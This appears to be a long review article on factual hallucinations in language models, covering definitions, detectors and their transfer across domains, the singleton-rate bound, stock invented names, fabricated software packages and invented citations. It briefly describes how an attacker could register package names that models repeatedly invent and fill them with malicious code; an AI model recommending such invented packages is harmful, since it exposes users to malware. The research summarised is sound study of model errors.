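# Patterns in language models' factual hallucinations, and whether detectors trained on them work in new domains

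## What counts as a hallucination, an error signature and a domain

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting likely next words. Much of that text is true, but some is fluent and false, such as a wrong date, an official who never held the office, or a research paper that doesn't exist. Researchers call these false outputs hallucinations. Because the errors follow regularities, researchers have trained classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Some classifiers use only the text, and others use the activity inside the model. They often do well on examples like the ones they learned from, but it is less clear whether they work on other kinds.

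Citations are a convenient place to start because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. One paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cites a nonexistent article called "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras". The reference gives four authors, page numbers and a venue, the 2023 ICASSP signal-processing conference. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed this citation and 99 other invented ones that GPTZero, a Canadian AI-detection company, had found in 53 accepted papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers.

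The fake EST citation is hard to catch without looking it up, because its title sounds like those of real papers on event cameras and the authors' names are ordinary. Another fake in the collection is much easier to catch, since its authors are "John Smith and Jane Doe". A reference to a paper on something called EFL is harder than either, because it has a working identifier from the preprint server arXiv, but the link opens a real paper with a different title and different authors.

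### False about the world, or false to a document

A factual hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false about the world. Contradicting a document that the user supplied is a separate failure, and a model can commit either one without the other. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who supplies a text that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the text, they took place. The model answers "Paris", which is true about the world but contradicts the document. "Mars" would have been faithful to the document but false. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls a departure from the source a faithfulness hallucination, whether or not it is true, and a false claim about the world a factuality hallucination, whether or not the source supports it. The difference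 matters for detection because someone checking faithfulness can compare the output with the source, while a factual claim such as the EST citation comes with nothing to compare it to.

Bang and colleagues reserve the word hallucination for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, so a false statement about the world doesn't always count. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a year later a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, 2021, the answer is out of date but consistent with its training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. They do count a model's description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. They argue that the two faults need different remedies, because teaching a model to decline when it is unsure would prevent it from inventing the bookstore but would not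 correct its outdated answer about the Olympics.

The point about cures is fair, but defining hallucinations by the training data is awkward for detectors, because people outside the developer can seldom inspect that data. The benchmark itself has to assume that Wikipedia was part of it. In one of Ansari's cases, a citation to a nonexistent 2022 computer-vision paper also appears in an early version of someone else's preprint, so the model may have learned the reference exactly as it stood. Under the training-data definition, the citation would then not be a hallucination, even though the paper doesn't exist. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) more simply defines hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs, including those a model produces despite having the right answer stored. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing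 results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions rather than methods.

### Fabrication and corruption

False outputs also differ in how much of them is false. A fabrication names something that does not exist, such as the EST paper. A corruption names something real but gets one or more details wrong. Ansari gives the example of a reference to MuSR, a real paper on testing how language models reason. The reference omits two of the paper's authors, adds a false one, and gives the wrong conference and the wrong year (2023 instead of 2024).

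Of the 100 NeurIPS citations, Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted. Those shares are somewhat uncertain because one person did the coding and because GPTZero's tool, which flags references it cannot verify, probably catches nonexistent papers more often than real papers with one wrong author.

The mix also depends on what people ask for. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. All three models could search the web, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Omissions were the most common fault. In addition, 1.8% of the fields held a value with no verifiable source, which the study labels "fabricated", and 1.0% held a value from another real paper,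 which it labels "substituted". Both are corruptions in the sense above, since the paper itself exists. Separating them helps diagnose the cause, because a page range with no source suggests that the model made it up, while another paper's page range suggests that it retrieved the wrong record. Errors with such different origins might well leave different traces.

Other taxonomies divide hallucinations differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates claims that contradict known facts, such as that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, from claims that nobody can verify. *HAD* (2025) keeps roughly that division and includes a class for entities with no basis in the real world. Under the definition used for citations, the Edison claim is a corruption, because the telephone is real but the inventor is wrong.

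### Recognising the form, or checking the fact

Searching the ICASSP proceedings for the EST paper, or knowing them well enough to be sure it isn't there, is a way of checking a fact. Someone who doubts the names "John Smith and Jane Doe" because they look like placeholders is recognising an error by its form. Fact-checking fails where the database has gaps. Recognition by form relies on a learned pattern, so it fails when errors look different from the ones the pattern was learned from. It makes sense to ask whether a method carries over to a new domain only if the method relies on a learned pattern.

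An error signature is any measurable feature whose distribution differs between wrong and correct outputs. It need not appear in every error. For example, if 30% of fake references lacked an identifier and only 10% of real ones did, a missing identifier would be a weak error signature. A surface signature is visible in the output text alone, while an internal signature is found in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads or writes the text.

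*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes a detector built on surface signatures. Ten commercial models produced 69,557 citations, and a matching program compared them with three scholarly databases to label each one real or fake. A classifier then learned to predict those labels from features of the citation string, so it needs no database once trained. It distinguishes real citations from fake ones far better than chance.

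A citation's form can also reveal very little about whether the cited paper exists. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) told GPT-4o to cite only papers from a given span of years. The share of its citations that the checking program could match to a real paper fell from 23.5% to 1.9%, while the references stayed well formed and almost always obeyed the dates. In the unmatched references, each field looked right by itself, but the combination matched no publication.

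*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, found even less signal in the form of citations. A classifier given only metadata, such as whether an entry has an identifier, beat always guessing the more common class by 4.6 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Naser, because the test was meant to confirm that the benchmark's data offered no shortcut, and any margin under five points counted as a pass.

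A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the error label in the training data but has no real connection to whether an answer is wrong. Shortcuts can make even sophisticated detectors look better than they are. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) nearly matched a leading detector by guessing from the type of task alone.

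### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a vector of numbers for it, called the hidden state. The hidden state depends on the token and the text before it. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score.

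In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 64 layers. They fed the model's own references back into it with tags around each field, such as the author list, and collected the hidden states of the tokens inside the tags. They labelled each state by whether its field was correct, then trained a separate linear probe for every field at every layer. They chose linear probes because, if a weighted sum of a state's values can separate correct fields from incorrect ones, the information is fairly easy to read from the states without a more complex classifier.

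A probe may detect some difference between a model recalling and a model guessing, but it cannot supply the correct author because it contains no bibliography. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models only as a service usually don't give.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each model output a score, which is higher for outputs that look more suspicious. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

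AUROC is the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct output in which the detector gives the wrong output the higher score. Suppose a detector scores three wrong outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct outputs 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the wrong output at 0.4, which scores below the correct output at 0.5. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Naser's text classifier reached 0.876, or about seven pairs in eight. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold for an alarm or how many of the alarms would be false.

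A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank outputs backwards, giving lower scores to those with errors, though a value only slightly below 0.5 is usually noise. Dubanowska and colleagues report 0.395 for ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's attention and activations, on a task where LLaMA-2 7B had to turn structured data into prose. Reversing every score would give 0.605, but knowing to reverse them would require labels from that same task. Chance may account for part of the figure, because about 86% of the model's outputs on this task contained errors, which left few correct ones for comparison.

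### What can change between training and use

A domain is the set of conditions under which someone trains or tests a detector. Transfer is how well the detector performs in a domain from which it had no training labels. "New domain" can mean at least four things.

A new domain can mean a new subject. Naser put identically worded requests to the models in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology, so training a classifier on the engineering references and testing it on the biomedical ones would change the subject and little else. A change of topic within one field also counts. Chen and colleagues never let a topic appear in both training and test data, so even their ordinary scores measure performance on new computer-science topics.

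The task or the answer format can change even when the subject, such as a particular restaurant, stays the same. For example, a detector trained on short answers to questions may have to judge summaries, or prose that a model wrote from a table of data.

The kind of detail being checked can change while the subject, task and model stay the same. For example, a probe trained on wrong author names may be used to check years or venues in the same reference lists. Chen and colleagues tested this, and their probes scored between 0.812 and 0.922 on the field they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other fields, which is close to guessing.

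Finally, the generator, the language model whose output the detector checks, can change. Naser trained the text classifier on citations from all but one model and tested it on citations from the remaining one. It scored 0.834, compared with 0.876 in ordinary cross-validation. A probe is harder to transfer between models because its weights are fitted to one model's hidden states, and the same position in another model's vector means something else.

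Studies often change several of these at once. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of individual neurons in five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their six domains include answering trivia questions, judging whether a sentence of financial news is positive or negative, and spotting vulnerable code. Because subject and task change together, a drop in classifier performance between trivia and finance can't be attributed to the subject alone. A wrong sentiment label is also hardly a factual hallucination.

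Their summary measure is useful all the same. Write $A_{ij}$ for the AUROC of a classifier trained on domain $i$ and tested on domain $j$, with $n$ domains in all. The transfer gap is the mean AUROC inside the training domain minus the mean AUROC on the others:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \frac{\sum_{i} A_{ii}}{n} - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}}{n(n-1)}$$

With six domains, the first term averages 6 values per model and the second averages 30. Vaddi and Vaddi found a gap of 0.783 − 0.563 = 0.220. The classifiers beat guessing by 0.283 in their training domain and by 0.063 in other domains, so they kept a little over a fifth of their advantage. The gap needs to be read alongside both scores, because a detector that barely works in its training domain can't get much worse elsewhere. On vulnerable code, the average score in the training domain was only 0.585.

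Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different neurons and that hallucination has no universal signature. The gap of 0.220 isn't enough to establish this. It would appear if errors in law and errors in science left different traces in the model, but also if they left the same trace and each classifier had instead learned an easier shortcut from its own training data.

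## Invented names, dates and numbers, and why they follow patterns

Whether errors in law and errors in science share detectable patterns depends partly on how they arise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of this. It starts with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

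Language models have trouble with birthdays because birthdays don't follow a pattern. Spelling mostly does, so a model trained on enough English can spell a word that was rare in its training data, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name and job. Kalai and colleagues call facts like this arbitrary. If the training data didn't contain the fact, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

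### Facts that appear only once

Their central result is about base models. A base model has learned to predict a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining, but its developers have not yet turned it into an assistant.

Suppose a tiny training set holds ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two obscure people, one statement each. The obscure birthdays are singletons, facts that occur exactly once, so the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. (It is a share of statements. As a share of people it would be 2/4.)

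The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training data. If one of the ten statements is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that nothing about its subject remains. About 20% of new statements from the same source should therefore concern people who aren't in the data. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its source, so a good base model should produce birthday statements about unfamiliar people about as often as the source does. It has no information about those people, so any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. If 20% of the source's birthday statements are about unfamiliar people, about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the model's birthday statements will be false. The share of singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, indicates how common unfamiliar people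 are. The model may still get the singletons themselves right, since it can memorise a fact that appears once.

The formal version subtracts some corrections:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $w$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training statements. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146. The model's error rate must then be at least 18% minus $\delta$. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some model with $\delta = 0$ has an error rate of about the singleton rate, so with plenty of data the bound is nearly as high as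 it could be.

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance. For a language model, $\delta$ is a weaker check that compares the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above a certain probability with their total share in the source. If the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

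The proof by Kalai and colleagues relates generating statements to the easier problem of sorting true statements from false ones. The model is given an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and it counts a statement as true if it assigns it a high enough probability. A model with no information would missort half the statements, but almost everything it generated would be false. The proof shows that, apart from small corrections, a model's error rate in generating statements is at least twice its error rate in sorting them.

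Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but that bound did not account for the user's question or the option of answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the newer argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

### Why the guessing survives later training

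Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, could in principle teach the model to decline when it has no answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a blind guess at a birthday, worth 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

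They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This argument about incentives shows that the tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from training for those tests.

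### How far the singleton argument reaches

The main objection to the bound is that it applies to calibrated base models, which few people use. Kalai and colleagues concede that post-training can make a model less calibrated and can teach it to decline to answer. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception.

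The singleton rate is also an imprecise guide to the error rate in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and the models chose each item by looking only at the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%, so using the singleton rate as an estimate of the error rate would have given a figure about twice too high. This result is still consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

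Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate fixed and repeated a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about the repeated facts. With T5-Small, a small language model that they trained on made-up biographies, repetition late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. With two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased them, and only early repetition helped, by 8–10%. So the singleton rate pushes errors in the predicted direction, but other features of training can matter as much. (The two reviewers listed on the paper are Kalai and Vempala, so this isn't the most independent test of their theory.)

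### What fills the gap

The bound concerns how often a base model is wrong, not which wrong answer it gives. In the idealised setting, every date is equally likely to be correct, so wrong dates would show no pattern. In real text, however, some first names are much more common than others, chemists' names differ from footballers', and the year of a dissertation is usually a few decades after its author's birth. A model may have learned these patterns even if it lacks the particular fact, so its guess should be a name, date or number that is probable given the rest of the sentence.

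How strongly the guesses cluster also depends on how the model picks words. Suppose a model hasn't learned a French chemist's first name and gives "Pierre" a probability of 8%, with the rest spread over hundreds of other names. If it samples from those probabilities, it answers "Pierre" 8% of the time. If it always picks the most likely name, it calls every such chemist Pierre, so a slight preference in the training text can produce the same answer every time.

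This step is an inference from how pretraining works, and Kalai and colleagues don't prove it. The film experiment shows a crude version of it, though. A model that predicts each item only from the previous one can only join pairs that appear in its training data, so its false records combine real people, films and years incorrectly.

### Names

Measurements of how often models invent particular personal names come from requests for fiction rather than from failed attempts to state facts. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, using 30 prompts of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two thirds. The most common name among the GPT models was Elara Voss, which appeared in 23% of responses from the version that used it most.

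The names also depend on the character's job. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test in which Voss (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name characters in various roles, 100 times per role. The model named the software developer Marcus Chen every time and gave most of the spaceship pilots the surname Voss. The closest evidence on nationality is a comparison of languages. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that the overused names differ between languages as well as between models.

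They measured repetition by the chance that two characters picked at random from the same model's stories share a first name:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the number of characters in all. Without any countermeasure, the average was 7.3%. That is roughly what would happen if a model drew evenly from a list of just 14 names.

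These results support the idea of default names, but they also suggest that a value can be very probable for a model while being rare in the world. If models just copied the frequencies in their training text, the defaults would be common names, like "John Smith and Jane Doe" in the fake NeurIPS reference. Elara Voss is not a common name, and Brzozowski and Chung cite an investigation that found no trace of her before language models. Post-training probably accounts for part of this, because it tends to narrow a model's output to a few favoured choices. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

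Brzozowski and Chung also claim that some names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, appear together far more often than they would by chance, but their figures support a weaker claim. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a pair of characters, Vasquez appeared in 60% of responses and Chen in 30%, so independent choices would put them together in 18%. They appeared together in 23%, or seven of 30 responses, instead of the expected five or six. Across all nine Claude versions, the pair appeared in about 26 of 270 responses, roughly twice the number expected from the separate frequencies. The names do seem to be linked, but the sample is too small to tell how strongly in any one version.

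Stock names also change between model versions. The name Elena Vasquez fell from 66% of single-expert responses in Claude Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung read the decline as deliberate suppression, though a change of training data could also produce it. Banning the most common names doesn't restore variety. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of forbidden names, other names became the most common, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half. A detector that had learned to flag one generation's stock names would probably miss the next generation's.

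None of this shows that a model falls back on the same names when it fails to recall a real official or author. Stock names do turn up in documents that look factual. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journals that don't exist, and found 1,655 papers attributed to them. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they hadn't searched for any author. But someone evidently uploaded these records in bulk and deliberately backdated them, so they show where invented names end up and are little evidence of what a model does when its recall fails.

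### Dates and numbers

The evidence on dates is thinner and mostly anecdotal. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek gave Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave MIT and 2007. All three titles were wrong, but each would suit a thesis in his field. One was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games".

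Each wrong answer here is of the right type. The universities are all leading American ones, and the years are all within six years of the correct one. This would be expected if a model fills in a value that suits the context. Similarly, GPT-4o's invented references stayed within the range of years the user had asked for.

If the same account is right, wrong years should more often be round or recent, to the extent that those years are more common in the training text. A handful of answers is too few to test this. One of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday was 1 January, which many forms and databases use as a placeholder for a missing date, but that could easily be chance.

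Numbers raise a further difficulty because some follow from a rule and others don't. A town's population in a given year is close to an arbitrary fact, but anyone can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and find that there is only one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for that number ten times, it always answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7.

Counting letters is awkward for the model because its tokens are pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than single letters, not because it lacks training data about this word. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word out and counts reliably. A wrong population and a wrong letter count may look equally plausible, but they have different causes, and a detector trained on one wouldn't necessarily recognise the other.

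### Package names that don't exist

Software packages offer much better data, because invented names can be checked against a list. Programmers who use Python or JavaScript install ready-made code from public registries, and a registry either lists a package or it doesn't. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. They collected package names from installation commands in the code and asked each model which packages the task required. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the registries, including 205,474 distinct names.

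The rate of invented packages was 5.2% for the GPT models and 21.7% for the open ones. All 16 models date from early 2024 or before, and all invented Python packages more often when the question concerned topics or packages that had become popular in the past year. This fits the singleton argument, because a model has seen little text about recent packages, but Spracklen and colleagues didn't count how often each package occurred in the training data.

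Few of the invented package names are simple misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character changes separating each of 76,489 invented Python names from the nearest real one (turning "cat" into "cart" takes one). Only 13.4% of the names were one or two changes away, while 48.6% were at least six away. The researchers conclude that the inventions have little in common with real packages, but their measure compares only spelling. A name that joins two familiar programming words could be spelled very differently from every real package and still look normal to a programmer.

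Outdated knowledge explains almost none of the errors, because only 0.17% of the names had belonged to packages that the registry later deleted. Another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages offered as Python ones. The rest appear to be entirely made up.

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether the same inventions come back by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. They did this with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The original invention reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%.

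This split can't arise if every invention has the same chance of recurring. For 43% to recur in all ten runs, that chance would have to be about 92% per run, and then almost every invention would recur at least once. There must be at least two kinds of invention, those the model gives consistently for a certain prompt and those that come from a chance draw.

Models also invent names when they choose words less randomly. Spracklen and colleagues tried settings that discard unlikely words, which should remove errors due to bad luck, but the rate of invented packages rose slightly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports some benefit from removing the randomness entirely. Across eight models, several of them very small, 24.7% of Python package names were invented under ordinary random sampling. That fell to 19.3% when the models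 always took the likeliest next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the remaining inventions.

Giving models retrieved information lowered the rate to 11.5%, as one would expect if the inventions fill gaps in what a model has learned. The rates in this study also depend heavily on what counts as an invention. Counting modules from Python's standard library, which people don't need to install, would have raised the 24.7% to 32.3%. Spracklen and colleagues compared names only with the registry lists, so their rates may be somewhat too high because they include such modules.

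If a model repeatedly invents the same package name, an attacker can register that name and fill the package with malicious code. Detectors that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning can't catch an invention that is identical every time.

However, the inventions mostly recur within one model rather than across models. Of all the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several models came from the same families. Part of that figure must reflect one-off inventions, which were unlikely to appear twice anywhere. Still, a list of the fake packages one model invents most often would probably be of limited use for catching another's.

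Models can often recognise invented package names when asked. Asked whether a name was a valid Python package, three of the four models tested were right more than 75% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on other models' inventions than on its own (91% precision against 89%), so it seems to have learned which packages exist without always using that information when it writes code. This is a simpler explanation than the one Spracklen and colleagues suggest, which is that each model can detect its own error patterns.

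### How often newer models decline

A model that can tell a fake name from a real one could decline to answer instead of inventing something. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the benchmark's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of them and Gemma under 3%. Some more recent models decline far more often, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half.

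Recent models look less cautious in other tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report by the developers of an Arabic-centred model, measures how often models decline to answer, as a share of the questions they fail to answer correctly. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, two of the three leading commercial models in the comparison almost always guessed in these cases. The developers' own model scores well on this measure, so an independent check would be useful. The *KGHaluBench* percentages are shares of all questions, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Converted to the *Jais 3* measure, Llama's score would be about 51% and Gemma's about 4%.

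Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend on how unfamiliar the subject is. *HalluHard* (2026) asked models the same kinds of question about invented things and about real but obscure ones. Models handled the invented things fairly well, and their errors were concentrated on the obscure ones, possibly because models decline when a name is completely unfamiliar but answer when it is somewhat familiar, even if they lack the details. If so, as models get better at declining, a larger share of their remaining errors should be wrong details about real things. In the same benchmark, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering declined more often than the ordinary version, especially on obscure subjects, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

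A model that declines to answer a question can still make false claims in the same response. For *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that don't exist, researchers read 64 responses in which a model had declined. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related subjects, and in 11 of those 23 responses the claims included something false or nonexistent. Counting every refusal as safe would miss these errors.

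## Invented citations

A reference to a research paper gives the authors, title, venue (the journal or conference), year and often a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the publication online. A model can get any of these right while getting the others wrong. So a bad reference can be invented or can be a real one with errors, and it can be hard to tell which.

### One reference, field by field

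Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, give an example from a NeurIPS 2025 paper, which cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" as a 2023 article by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Searches of Google Scholar, the computer-science index DBLP and other large databases found no such article.

Each field in the citation looks reasonable. The authors' names are so common that searching for either one returns many real people. The title describes a believable research problem in ordinary technical words. The journal's name is about as generic as the subject allows, and the year is recent enough that a reader wouldn't expect to know the paper. The citation omits the DOI, volume and page numbers, which would be the quickest details to check.

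A real reference can look just as bare, though, and not every untraceable reference comes from a language model. Xu and colleagues also found a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a paper from OSDI 2021, an operating-systems conference, without naming any authors. They checked the complete proceedings, and it isn't there. ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022, so a person probably made that mistake.

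### Four common faults

Zhao and colleagues collected 17,443 references from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two smaller open models to study prompts that restrict what a model may cite. They inspected references that their program couldn't match and found four recurring faults.

They call pairing a real venue with a nonexistent title "venue laundering". The fake EST citation is an example, because ICASSP is a real conference. In "author bricolage", a model combines the surnames of people in the right field who never wrote a paper together. Each person turns up in a search, so the fake is exposed only by searching for them as coauthors.

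Models sometimes write a DOI that has the correct form but leads nowhere, and sometimes omit the DOI or write "n/a". They often omitted it when the prompt told them not to claim access to memorised training documents, an instruction meant to imitate the policies of commercial writing tools. Under that instruction, the share of Llama's references with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points, which made the references harder to check without making them more accurate.

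The remaining fault is "title drift", in which a cited title nearly paraphrases a real one. It is the hardest to classify because the model may have imperfectly reproduced a particular title from its training data, or it may have generated a typical title for the topic that happens to resemble a real one.

Zhao and colleagues don't count how often each fault occurs, but Ansari gives some figures for the 100 NeurIPS citations. In 29, a valid link led to the wrong work, as in the EFL reference. All 100 combined at least two faults, and 50 of the 66 completely fabricated citations had a title that suited the subject. Ansari takes this as a sign that the fabrications are tailored to how superficially people check references. A simpler explanation is that a model picking likely words for a paper on event cameras will produce a title about event cameras, whether or not anybody checks it.

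### Authors fail most often

Chen and colleagues made the largest comparison of individual citation fields. They asked nine open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters for references on 50 computer-science topics and checked 108,000 of the references. The table gives the percentage of correct entries for four models when the prompt asked for 15 references.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
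|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

Author names were the least accurate field for all nine models. DOI accuracy varied widely between models. Among the other fields, venues were usually the next least accurate, while titles and years were more accurate and about equally so. Chen and colleagues say this order holds in every configuration, but the model in the last row got more venues right than titles.

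They attribute the order to how models store bibliographic knowledge. Chance must also explain some of it, because some fields are easier to guess than others. A topic suggests a few likely venues and a narrow range of years, while an author list usually contains several names. A model that independently got each of four names right 70% of the time would get the whole list right only 24% of the time.

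Many of these errors are corruptions of real references. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 40.2% of titles right but only 13.1% of author lists, so at least 27% of its references paired a correct title with wrong authors.

The same model got more DOIs right than titles, so at least 13% of its references have a DOI counted as correct and a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model memorised an unusually large number of identifiers. But the mismatch could happen if the checking program accepted any DOI that led to a real paper, even a different one. Some of the DOIs counted as correct would then have the same fault that Ansari found in 29 of the NeurIPS citations.

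The citation style named in the prompt, such as APA or IEEE, had no measurable effect. Across eight styles, the error rate for any one field varied by less than four percentage points. However, the models had to return every reference as the same five labelled fields, so the experiment didn't test whether a reference's layout matters.

Position in the list did matter. The first two references in a response had clearly lower error rates than the third, after which the rate levelled off. A model probably starts with the papers it knows best. Longer lists were accordingly worse: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base gave correct titles for 57.1% of references in lists of five, but for 32.5% in lists of 15. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30, which makes sense if most of the damage comes early. (Several of Chen's models did keep getting worse between 10 and 15.)

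Chen and colleagues also conclude that training a model to imitate a reasoning model's output harms its recall. The table's results for the 14-billion-parameter models support this, but those for the 32-billion pair are less clear. With 15 references per prompt, the 32-billion model trained on reasoning output did worse on titles and DOIs but slightly better on authors, at 13.3% against 13.1%.

### Recent years

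Xu and colleagues checked references from 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 40 areas of computer science. Their program looked only for a matching title, so it could catch nonexistent papers but not wrong authors. Of the 331,809 references it could read, 50.3% had no match. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

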